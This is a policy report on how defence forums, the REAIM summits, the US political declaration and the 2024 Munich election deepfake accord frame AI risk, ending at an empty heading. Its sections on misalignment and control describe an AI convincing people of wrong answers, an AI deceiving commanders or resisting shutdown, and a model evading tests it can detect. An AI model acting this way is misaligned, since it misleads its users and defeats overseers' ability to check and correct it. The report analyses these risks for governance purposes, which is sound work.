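# How defence and security forums have described the risks of frontier AI since 2023

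## What defence forums are and four ways they describe AI risk

Defence and security forums are regular meetings at which ministers, generals, diplomats, company executives and scholars discuss threats to states. Most make no decisions, but governments send people because a minister can give a speech that both allies and rivals hear, then meet several counterparts privately the same afternoon. AI has been a topic at all the large forums since 2023, but speakers who call it a risk often mean different things: a rival getting ahead in AI, terrorists using chatbots, generals having too little time to make decisions, or machines no longer obeying people.

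The German publisher Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist founded the Munich Security Conference in 1963 as a private initiative, and a foundation has backed it since 2018. Each February it brings together more than 450 politicians, officers, executives and campaigners. Its organisers think of it as a "marketplace of ideas". They broadcast most of the debates and also give officials protected space for informal talks.

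The Shangri-La Dialogue is named after the Singapore hotel where it has met since 2002. A British think tank, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), runs it with generous backing from Singapore's government. Defence ministers speak and take questions on stage. Nobody has to agree on a text at the end, according to The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023). Much of the business happens in bilateral meetings elsewhere in the hotel, and IISS counted 121 of them in 2023.

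Halifax, Canada, hosts a smaller meeting each November for participants from democracies. About 300 people took part in 2025, according to Policy Magazine's *This Year in Halifax* (2025).

China has its own venue, the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, which dates from 2006. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*, its hosts are a military science association under the Chinese army's academy and a state think tank with ties to the foreign ministry. About 1,800 people from 100 countries attended in 2025, a few months after China's defence minister stayed away from the forum in Singapore. One observer told the German broadcaster DW that some "forum shopping" was going on. Nimbalkar, in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, argues that hosts so close to the state can turn talk into policy, which an independent think tank cannot do. That is plausible,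 though Nimbalkar names no policy that began in a session there.

Unlike the other venues here, NATO summits bind allies to a common text. The alliance's heads of state and government meet and publish what they have agreed as a declaration or communiqué. NATO takes no votes, so a text goes out only when every ally can accept it. A committee of deputy ambassadors drafts the text, and NATO's committees and military commands then carry out the decisions.

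The newest series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals only with military AI, and attending states can endorse a text without taking on a legal duty.

### From speeches to communiqués

Of the things a forum produces, a speech requires the least commitment. Companies and think tanks also hold side events, which may not involve any government. Some groups make voluntary pledges, as 25 technology companies did at Munich in 2024 when they promised to work against harmful AI content in elections. States can go further and endorse a political declaration, which commits them to a principle but is not legally binding. They have not gone beyond such declarations on military AI. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, finds "no binding agreement" on the responsible use of military AI. A NATO communiqué carries more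 weight than any of these, because an organisation with staff and commands has to act on it.

An agenda is therefore decent evidence of what people in defence and security think ministers should discuss, but poor evidence of what their governments do. The Munich organisers also deliberately include issues that are not yet among the security community's top priorities, so a panel on AI may show what the hosts think ministers ought to worry about rather than what already worries them.

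Speeches can also get policy wrong. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024), written by a regular conference panellist, says that US defence officials have repeatedly reassured audiences by promising that Pentagon policy would always keep a "human in-the-loop". The Pentagon has never had such a policy.

Some participants doubt that the talk is worth much. At the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, asked for "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs". Tan (2026) defends such conferences against him in *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats*, conceding that they do not change the world through diplomacy but arguing that they let states exchange views and make their positions clear.

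### Frontier AI, misalignment and loss of control

Governments first described the dangers of the most capable AI in a shared text at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the text, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The models the term covers therefore change as the technology advances, and a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one. The signatories attributed the danger to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control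 relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought either misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm.

The text the governments signed largely omits the concerns that dominate a defence conference. It contains nothing about weapons, armed forces or a race between states. Britain's technology secretary, rather than its defence secretary, opened the meeting.

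*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a recurring scientific review that Bletchley led to, helps explain the phrase "alignment with human intent". It calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. This can happen without malice. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made a system better at convincing people that its answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

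One possible consequence is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues use only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

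Misalignment and loss of control are related but distinct. A system that reliably pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A misaligned system may still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

The same researchers graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Overall they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies found some signs of most of the properties, but mainly in artificial test settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The grade may be too high, because Uuk and colleagues chose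 studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. It could also be too low, because the studies covered models available up to mid-2025, already a generation old when the assessment appeared, and because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be irresponsible. On this evidence, a minister can fairly say that loss of control is unproven, but not that it has been refuted.

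### Why "control" misleads a defence audience

Even specialists use "loss of control" loosely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write at length about losing control often never establish what control is. The problem is worse in defence, where the phrase already had other meanings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed its uses in several safety-critical industries and found at least four in defence alone: an enemy taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, lost or stolen information, mishaps in air combat, and interference with command and control. A page from the Royal Australian Air Force uses the phrase in another sense, describing the spread of military AI, together with weak governance, as a sign of "a growing loss of control".

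The most common confusion, though, is with human control of force, the demand that a person, not a machine, should decide on the use of a weapon. Diplomats have argued about this for more than a dozen years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and they usually call it "meaningful human control". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock. Some think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think it is enough that an engineer wrote part of the targeting software years earlier, even if the weapon then picks its targets alone.

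Whichever reading is adopted, the subject is still who decides to fire, which is a very different question from misalignment. A landmine kills without any human decision at the moment of the explosion, yet it does exactly what its makers intended. Conversely, an officer could personally approve every strike on the advice of a model that conceals what it is doing. The problem in that case would be misalignment, even though humans still formally controlled the use of force.

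People who work on weapons sometimes draw this line on purpose. Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that a single human-level AI in charge of many functions was "highly speculative" and so less relevant to its inquiry. That may have been sensible for an inquiry into weapons, but it also means that a long and serious discussion of "human control" can leave out loss of control entirely.

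### Who or what causes the harm?

The vocabulary of AI risk is unreliable, so it helps to ask who or what each speaker says causes the harm. There are four common answers.

1. A rival that gets or uses AI first (the competition framing).
2. People who use AI to do harm, such as terrorists, hackers or propagandists (the misuse framing).
3. Leaders and commanders whose judgement AI hurries or distorts in a crisis (the escalation framing). The usual worry here is decision compression, the shrinking of the time people have to assess a situation before they must act.
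4. The AI system itself (the loss-of-control framing).

Where people think the harm comes from tends to shape the remedy they favour. Building faster is the natural response to a threat from a rival, but it may make things worse if the threat comes from the AI system itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American politicians use the threat from rivals to argue against regulation. It gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

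Speakers who describe AI as a competition often call it an arms race. According to the literature review in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject that label for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though they accept that there could be a race in its military applications. This objection hardly affects how speeches are sorted, because a speaker who says "arms race" is still describing the danger as coming from someone else.

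Four invented remarks show how the question works.

The warning that "before long, any extremist with a laptop will have an expert virologist at his side" describes misuse, however powerful the model is, because the extremist causes the harm and the AI does what he asks.

The warning that "the president will have six minutes to decide, and the computers will have used up five of them" is about escalation. The harm comes from people having to act in a crisis before they can think, not from malice or from a machine with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive kind of loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control wears away. The warning would move towards this category if the speaker's complaint were that nobody could take the decisions back from the machines even in peacetime.

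The remark "Our forces will never field a weapon without human control" is about human control of force, though it sounds like the fourth framing, loss of control. The harm would come from a military that let a weapon choose its own targets, even if the weapon worked perfectly. The remark would fit the fourth framing only if the speaker feared that the system would resist or deceive the people in charge of it.

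"If Beijing builds a machine that nobody can switch off, we all lose" is hard to classify because the machine does the damage but a rival builds it. We also need to ask whether the speaker would be as worried if the same machine were in Virginia. If so, the speaker fears the system itself. If the next sentence is "so we must get there first", the speaker is treating loss of control as part of the competition and as another reason to hurry.

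### Closed rooms, thin reporting and sponsors

Any count of such remarks depends on what outsiders can hear, so it could miss talk of misalignment in private. The Halifax International Security Forum (2025) held its eight plenaries on the record. But the two sessions whose titles were plainly about AI, "Artificial Advantages: China's Intelligent Approach" and "Smart Power: The AI Fight for the Future", were under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Munich's roundtables, for up to 35 people, are also under that rule or off the record, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Technology* page. In Singapore, IISS publishes a report of the open sessions but not of ministers' private meetings.

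Official texts have a different kind of gap. The leaders' declaration from The Hague in 2025 was the shortest of any NATO summit, and *Annotated 2025 NATO Summit Declaration* (Taylor, 2025) suggests that the omissions may reveal as much as the pledges. However, NATO decides by consensus, so a single unwilling ally can keep a subject out, and its absence does not prove that nobody raised it.

Press reports fill only some of the gaps. The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026) presents cyber and AI as part of "the architecture of security itself", but it quotes no speakers on AI, so readers cannot tell what AI risks anyone there feared.

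Some speakers at these forums have a commercial interest in AI. An executive from Google Cloud spoke at the Halifax session on China's AI, and Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer was the only listed speaker at the "AI Fight" dinner. The Halifax International Security Forum's *Partners* page lists Apple and the arms maker Saab among its 2024 partners, and technology companies also sponsor the Singapore meeting. Munich caps each supporter's contribution at 8 percent of the conference's budget, which the Munich Security Conference's *Partners and Sponsors* page presents as a guarantee of independence. The cap limits the influence of any one donor, but not of an industry whose members want similar things. An executive's warning may still be true, but a company that sells computing to governments has a commercial reason to describe AI as a contest its customers might lose, and its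 remarks are weaker evidence of what defence ministries believe than a minister's own.

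## The military AI summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Each REAIM summit on military AI ends with a text that governments can endorse or decline. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and governments have adopted three texts since 2023.

### The Hague, 2023

About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). In the 25-point REAIM Call to Action (2023), governments invited states to write national strategies for military AI, train the people who use it and share what they learn. They also agreed that humans should stay responsible for decisions made with AI. In much of the rest, the signatories admit the limits of their knowledge, writing that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the consequences of military AI.

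The signatories listed unreliable systems, unclear liability, unintended consequences and unintended escalation as dangers. They also raised competition from the start, warning that a military might fall behind if it adopted AI too slowly, and might cause accidental harm if it adopted AI before testing it properly.

Press reports disagree about which countries signed at The Hague. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* put the number at more than 60, but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) names 57, including the United States and China. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, also gives 57 and adds that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not to sign. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration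 on AI use in military* (2026) says China did not sign at either of the first two summits, but the Dutch list shows that it signed at The Hague.

### Seoul, 2024

More than 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial roundtable in Seoul on 10 September 2024, and 61 supported the outcome, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States supported it, and Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that China did not. The summit drew 1,952 people from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

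The 20-point Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific about what could go wrong. Governments traced the risks to design flaws, biased data, misuse and AI's possible interaction with regional conflicts, and they mentioned an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for war. These risks all appear in a single paragraph, which does not include the danger that an AI system might act against the people in charge of it.

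The signatories asked states to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, keep AI from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, and preserve human judgement and control over the use of force. They also wanted humans to keep control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. They assured defence ministries that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development.

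### A Coruña, 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee reported that 35 of the 85 states there endorsed the outcome on the closing day. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 states by July. Neither the United States nor China is on it.

The REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) is the most practical of the three texts. It recommends that each defence ministry appoint a senior official for responsible AI, keep audit trails, report incidents and certify systems for the uses it has tested. It also suggests arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

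It is also the only one of the three to list "loss of control" as a risk, alongside miscalculation, bias and escalation. The signatories expected that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and in this context named artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities in all areas, and artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They mentioned "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" and encouraged research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

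The significance of this is debatable. Nobody defined "loss of control", and the phrase already had several meanings in defence, so it would also cover a drone that loses its radio link. The reference to superintelligence makes the more worrying reading plausible. But the signatories asked states only to "recognise the need to consider" the risks of emergent behaviour, which is a very weak request, and the two countries whose companies build the most capable models did not endorse it.

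| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Attendance | About 2,000 people, 100 countries | 1,952 people, 96 countries | 85 states |
| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
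| "Loss of control" in the text | No | No | Yes |

### Why fewer states signed

Delegates told Waldersee that bad relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of joint agreements. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), also blame lost momentum, since the organisers had planned the summit for 2025. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

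The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country hosted the summit in The Hague, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" in which everyone might be safer if all states accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

The Dutch and Spanish lists give some support to the transatlantic explanation. Twenty-four of the 57 signatories from The Hague did not sign in 2026, including Poland and all three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection. But Ukraine, which has at least as much reason to keep Washington friendly, did sign, and worries about the alliance cannot explain why Malaysia, Qatar and Zimbabwe dropped out. Twelve states on the Spanish list had not signed in 2023, including Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

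The sentence about nuclear weapons that appeared in Seoul was dropped in A Coruña. A Global Commission, which the Dutch government had announced at the first summit, had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Those votes explain the lack of a treaty better than they explain the omission, because the United States had accepted the sentence in Seoul. According to the US treasury secretary, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026), the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans. The United States seems to object to obligations, or to the forum, more than to the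 principle.

### The US declaration, measure by measure

On 16 February 2023, as the summit in The Hague was closing, the United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It published an updated version that November, when the first group of other countries signed. By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsing states, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That October, the US deputy defence secretary put the number at "close to 60", DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

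The best guide to what the drafters meant is a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration, which makes the commentary good evidence of its purpose, though hardly an independent review. The two explain that "military AI capabilities" takes in far more than weapons. It includes software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or runs the payroll. The endorsing states agreed on ten measures for all of it:

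- A: Armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice, so a diplomat's signature is not enough.
- B: States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could protect civilians.
- C: Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems. The Pentagon's model for this is its review of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.
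- D: States should minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate choices, such as promotion software that favours air defence officers because the army is short of them.
- E: Personnel should take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI.
- F: A state's own defence staff should be able to audit a system's methods, data and documentation. Outsiders gain no such right.
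- G: People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine without thinking.
- H: Every system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its engineers should design it for them.
- I: States should test systems rigorously within those uses for as long as the systems are in service. If a system goes on learning, they should monitor it to make sure its safety features have not degraded.
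- J: States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Endorsing governments also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Each government decides what is appropriate, and nobody inspects the results.

### Engineering faults or misalignment?

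Measure J comes closest to addressing misalignment. Read literally, it covers unintended behaviour whatever the cause. A model pursuing an aim that its developers never meant to give it is behaving in an unintended way, as is a drone with a faulty sensor, and a state that follows the measure should be able to switch off either. Steene and Jenks write that safeguards under the measure should be stricter when the possible consequences are more serious.

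But measure J works only if people notice the behaviour and the system doesn't prevent them from stopping it. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket with AI that monitors the flight and, if something goes wrong, destroys the vehicle faster than a person could. A rocket veering off course is easy to see, and it doesn't resist being destroyed. Safety researchers worry most about systems that might hide what they are doing or resist being switched off, and the ten measures don't address either problem.

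Testing under measure I has a similar weakness. The agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place would have passed every test in which the coin was still there. Good testers would move the coin, but measure I directs them to test within a system's well-defined uses, and misaligned behaviour may appear only outside those uses.

I don't think the drafters should have foreseen all this in early 2023, and a broad duty may well stay useful longer than a list of known failures. A defence ministry that took J seriously today would have to find out whether its monitoring works on a model that can tell when it is being tested. Still, the examples and the emphasis on design and documentation suggest that the drafters were thinking of engineering faults and that their wording covers misalignment more or less by accident.

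The declaration does not mention general-purpose models, but its definition of AI, the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, is wide enough to include them. Measure H fits them badly because they are valuable for not needing their uses settled in advance. Steene and Jenks themselves observe that a vaguer purpose makes unintended functions and outcomes more likely. A ministry could comply by approving a model for one task at a time, such as summarising reports but not proposing targets. This would limit what staff may ask the model to do but leave its other abilities in place.

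The texts from The Hague and Seoul do not mention general-purpose models, and the one from A Coruña skips them and refers to general intelligence and superintelligence. Governments did have the vocabulary to discuss such models. At the Bletchley summit, which opened on 1 November 2023, the United States joined in the warning about frontier models and loss of control. On the opening day, the US vice-president announced the first 32 endorsements of the declaration on military AI that the United States was promoting, which mentions neither.

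### The United Nations vote and the Geneva exchanges

In 2023, China recommended that states deal with military AI through the UN. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a General Assembly resolution that widened the discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons. Multilateral talks had until then dealt only with those weapons, leaving out uses such as intelligence and logistics, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

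In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It provided for three days of talks, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes the negotiations in Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026). Several delegations asked what kind of meeting they would be agreeing to. A proposal for webinars drew little enthusiasm, and the sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was vague enough to satisfy most delegations. Some delegations sought confirmation that the talks would not prejudice their future positions. The American delegation repeated that it did not want global governance of AI at the UN.

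The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Their only required product was a factual summary for the Secretary-General, so the most they could directly achieve was a better understanding of what each participant wanted. Six weeks later, Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treated the discussions as a new forum for work on international norms. They were cautious about its prospects, citing the fragmented existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make norms together.

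### Disarmament bodies or defence conferences

Ong argues that if the UN exchanges achieve little, big defence conferences could do the same work with a better chance of success. Diplomats at the UN traditionally favour restrictions and treat military AI as a disarmament issue, which groups a general-purpose technology with chemical and biological weapons. Defence ministries want to adopt AI quickly and have little interest in a process that starts from restriction. The officials who buy and use the systems would attend these conferences, where like-minded countries could start with something small, such as cooperation on testing, and build on it.

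Ong cites the protection of underwater infrastructure as a precedent. Officials discussed it at the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2025, and countries launched guiding principles there a year later. That effort succeeded, but it was an easier case. A navy gives up very little by helping to guard a cable, whereas a military that limits its AI may lose an advantage over a rival, the dilemma Brekelmans described. Ong also admits that it is unclear how such talks would be organised. Singapore's government helps fund the Shangri-La Dialogue, so a Singaporean official has some reason to think well of it.

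REAIM is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. It began outside the UN, defence ministries helped organise it, companies showed their products there, and its signatories were careful to say that responsibility need not slow innovation. Even so, China did not sign in 2024, and the United States did not sign in 2026. This is a serious objection if the aim is a rule that rivals will follow. It matters less for Ong's main aim, since allies can agree on how to test an AI system without China's consent.

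The case for the UN rests on its broader participation. The resolution won nearly four times as many votes as the A Coruña text has signatures, many of them from states that will never build advanced military AI but may have it used against them. Ong accepts that such a vote gives the UN a strong mandate, and calls the exchanges the most formal UN process on military AI so far. But agreeing to three days of talks demands almost nothing of states, which weakens the case. The UN and REAIM need not compete, as Harjani and Liu see the resolutions as a way of taking ideas from REAIM to a broader group of states.

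The United States and Russia are also less hostile to UN work on military AI than their votes suggest. Both helped to fund a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR set up in the summer of 2026, as did China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October UNIDIR announced a forum at the centre for governments, companies and researchers, and said it planned to develop voluntary guidelines for industry. Washington and Moscow may be willing to fund expert work as long as it does not lead to negotiations.

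UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, told reporters that it was hard to assess how close the world was to machines acting outside human control. He gave the example of AI gradually spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance until it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". This is passive loss of control, which can happen even if every system works exactly as its makers intended.

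## The election deepfake accord signed at Munich in 2024

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies launched the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. In this voluntary accord, they promised to act against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated recordings or pictures of things that people never said or did.

Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced the accord in Munich, and twelve other companies, including Elon Musk's X, joined them, as PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). More than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote that year. In January, somebody had used an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice in phone calls asking people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

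The Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories, up from 25 on an earlier version of its page about the accord. They include model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, social networks such as TikTok and Snap, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and Arm, which designs computer processors. GitHub and LinkedIn signed separately, although Microsoft owns both. The list does not include Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, or any telephone company.

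### What the companies promised

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as AI-made audio, video or images realistic enough to convince people. The content must either deceive people about how a candidate, election official or other important figure in the election looks, sounds or acts, or give voters false information about when, where or how they can lawfully vote.

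The definition excludes written text, so the accord does not cover fake news articles or false text from a chatbot, however convincing. The companies also left out models meant for research or mainly for sale to other businesses. They acknowledged that people can deceive voters with "cheapfakes", which are media manipulated by ordinary means such as editing, but made no promises about them.

The companies set themselves seven goals: prevention, provenance (attaching signals that show where content came from), detection, "responsive protection" (responding quickly and proportionately to incidents), evaluation, public awareness, and resilience. The phrase "reasonable precautions", which the press picked up, comes from the prevention goal. The companies aimed at "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions against the creation of deceptive content. The "and/or" meant that a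 company could meet the wording by doing only research. Each company could also judge for itself what was reasonable.

To reach these goals they made eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What they left to their own discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | To support tools that identify AI images or certify authentic content, keep investing in provenance, and work toward machine-readable marks on realistic AI output | Which tools to support, and when marking is "appropriate" |
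| 2. Assessment | To assess the models the accord covers for election risks | The method, the timing and whether to publish anything |
| 3. Detection | To seek to detect public fakes on their own platforms that people could mistake for real | The means, since the text gives only what this "might include" |
| 4. Response | To seek to address "appropriately" the fakes they detect | Whether to remove, label or leave a fake |
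| 5. Cooperation | To share best practices and explore ways of sharing tools and technical signals | Whether any sharing of tools follows from the exploring |
| 6. Transparency | To tell the public how they deal with such content | The form, for which publishing a policy is one example |
| 7. Outside experts | To keep engaging with civil society groups and academics | Whom to consult and what to do with the advice |
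| 8. Public awareness | To support efforts to educate the public | The choice among several examples, such as campaigns or open-source tools |

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, later graded the companies in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The study's appendix classifies phrases in the accord like "by sharing best practices" as binding and phrases like "this might include" as non-binding. This reading is sensible, but "binding" here means only that the wording is firm. The accord has no penalties, no inspectors and no duty to report to anyone in particular. The companies made their commitments "through 2024", so they expired about ten and a half months after the signing.

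Some readers of the accord have credited the companies with promises they did not make. The Brennan Center (2024) wrote of commitments to "remove deceptive content when needed", but the fourth commitment does not mention removal, and its examples are publishing policies and adding context. The companies also did not commit to stopping their models from making fakes. Prevention is one of the accord's goals, but the steps under the first commitment all concern identifying or tracing existing content, and the second requires a company only to study how people might abuse its models, with the eventual aim of better controls. Another goal, evaluation, which means learning together from what happened, has no clear counterpart among the commitments.

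Some of this vagueness was reasonable. The companies said they would take care to protect satire, documentary work and political expression. A strict duty to delete fakes would have made a handful of American companies the judges of political speech in dozens of countries, often in the last days of a campaign. That is a good reason for the vague wording of the fourth commitment, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to keep its assessment of its own models private.

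### The New Hampshire call under the eight commitments

The Biden call came a few weeks before the accord, so it is a fair test of what the companies thought they were responding to. The call fits the accord's definition because it was AI-generated audio that faked a candidate's voice to deceive people.

The company whose software produced the voice had the best chance of preventing the fake phone call. If it had signed the accord, it would have been working under the first commitment toward a machine-readable mark on the recording, such as a watermark or signed metadata. A mark might have helped investigators trace the file later, but people answering the phone could not have read it, and metadata is lost when a file is played over a phone line. Under the second commitment, the company would have assessed its model and presumably noticed that it could imitate the president. The obvious next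 step would have been to block the voices of well-known politicians. That would have been a "reasonable precaution", and probably the only measure that could have stopped this recording, but none of the eight commitments required it. The accord would not have applied if the company had sold its software mainly to businesses.

The third and fourth commitments concern fakes on the signatories' own online platforms. No telephone company signed, so these commitments would not have helped the people who received the calls. They would have mattered only if somebody had posted the recording on X or TikTok, which could have labelled it. Under the fifth, companies might have shared a technical signature of the recording afterwards, which would have helped to catch copies. The sixth and seventh, on transparency and consulting experts, would have made no difference that day. The eighth might have made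 some listeners more suspicious if an education campaign had reached them in time.

Ordinary telecoms law had more effect. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined the person behind the call $6 million under robocall rules that apply whether or not the caller uses AI. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They add that the call used a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have produced about as easily. Blocking AI imitations of Biden's voice might therefore have delayed the caller only until he hired an impersonator.

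### Did the companies keep their promises?

CyberScoop reported that, three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers warned that they had not seen enough concrete action. In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had spoken at the launch, wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done. They had another chance to report in September, through the accord's website, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information in December.

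The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the fullest assessment of the results. It compares each company's claims in the three sets of reports with the eight commitments, and records whether the company met each one, partly met it, or reported nothing or made no progress. It leaves out commitments that made no sense for a company's business, such as content policies for a designer of processors.

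About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports addressed 66.4 percent of the commitments, or a little over five of the eight, compared with 75 percent for the answers to Warner. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported in all three ways.

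The information the companies gave Warner varied in quality as well as quantity. Google said it had put €25 million into media literacy and had set up panels with election information on several services. X told him that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what the teams did. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but did not say what it had contributed.

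These figures measure what companies reported doing, and the Brennan Center accepted every claim because it had no way to check. Its lowest rating could mean either that a company had done nothing or that it had not reported what it did, and about two-thirds of those ratings went to companies that had sent no report at all. Ratings also depended on how much detail a company gave. Google received only partial marks for public education for a vague sentence on the accord's website, but full marks for the same commitment in its more detailed letter to Warner. (The combined score used each company's best answer.) Anthropic covered seven commitments in its reply to Warner and received the lowest rating for the eighth, public education, because the reply did not mention it.

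The study cannot show how many of the promises the companies kept, but it does show that many companies neglected the sixth commitment, on transparency, which was among the easiest to fulfil. The Brennan Center blames the accord's design, because the signatories had agreed on no common measures of progress, had left out civil society groups, and had given no outsider the right to audit them. It recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by a board of outside experts.

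### How much AI deception the 2024 elections saw

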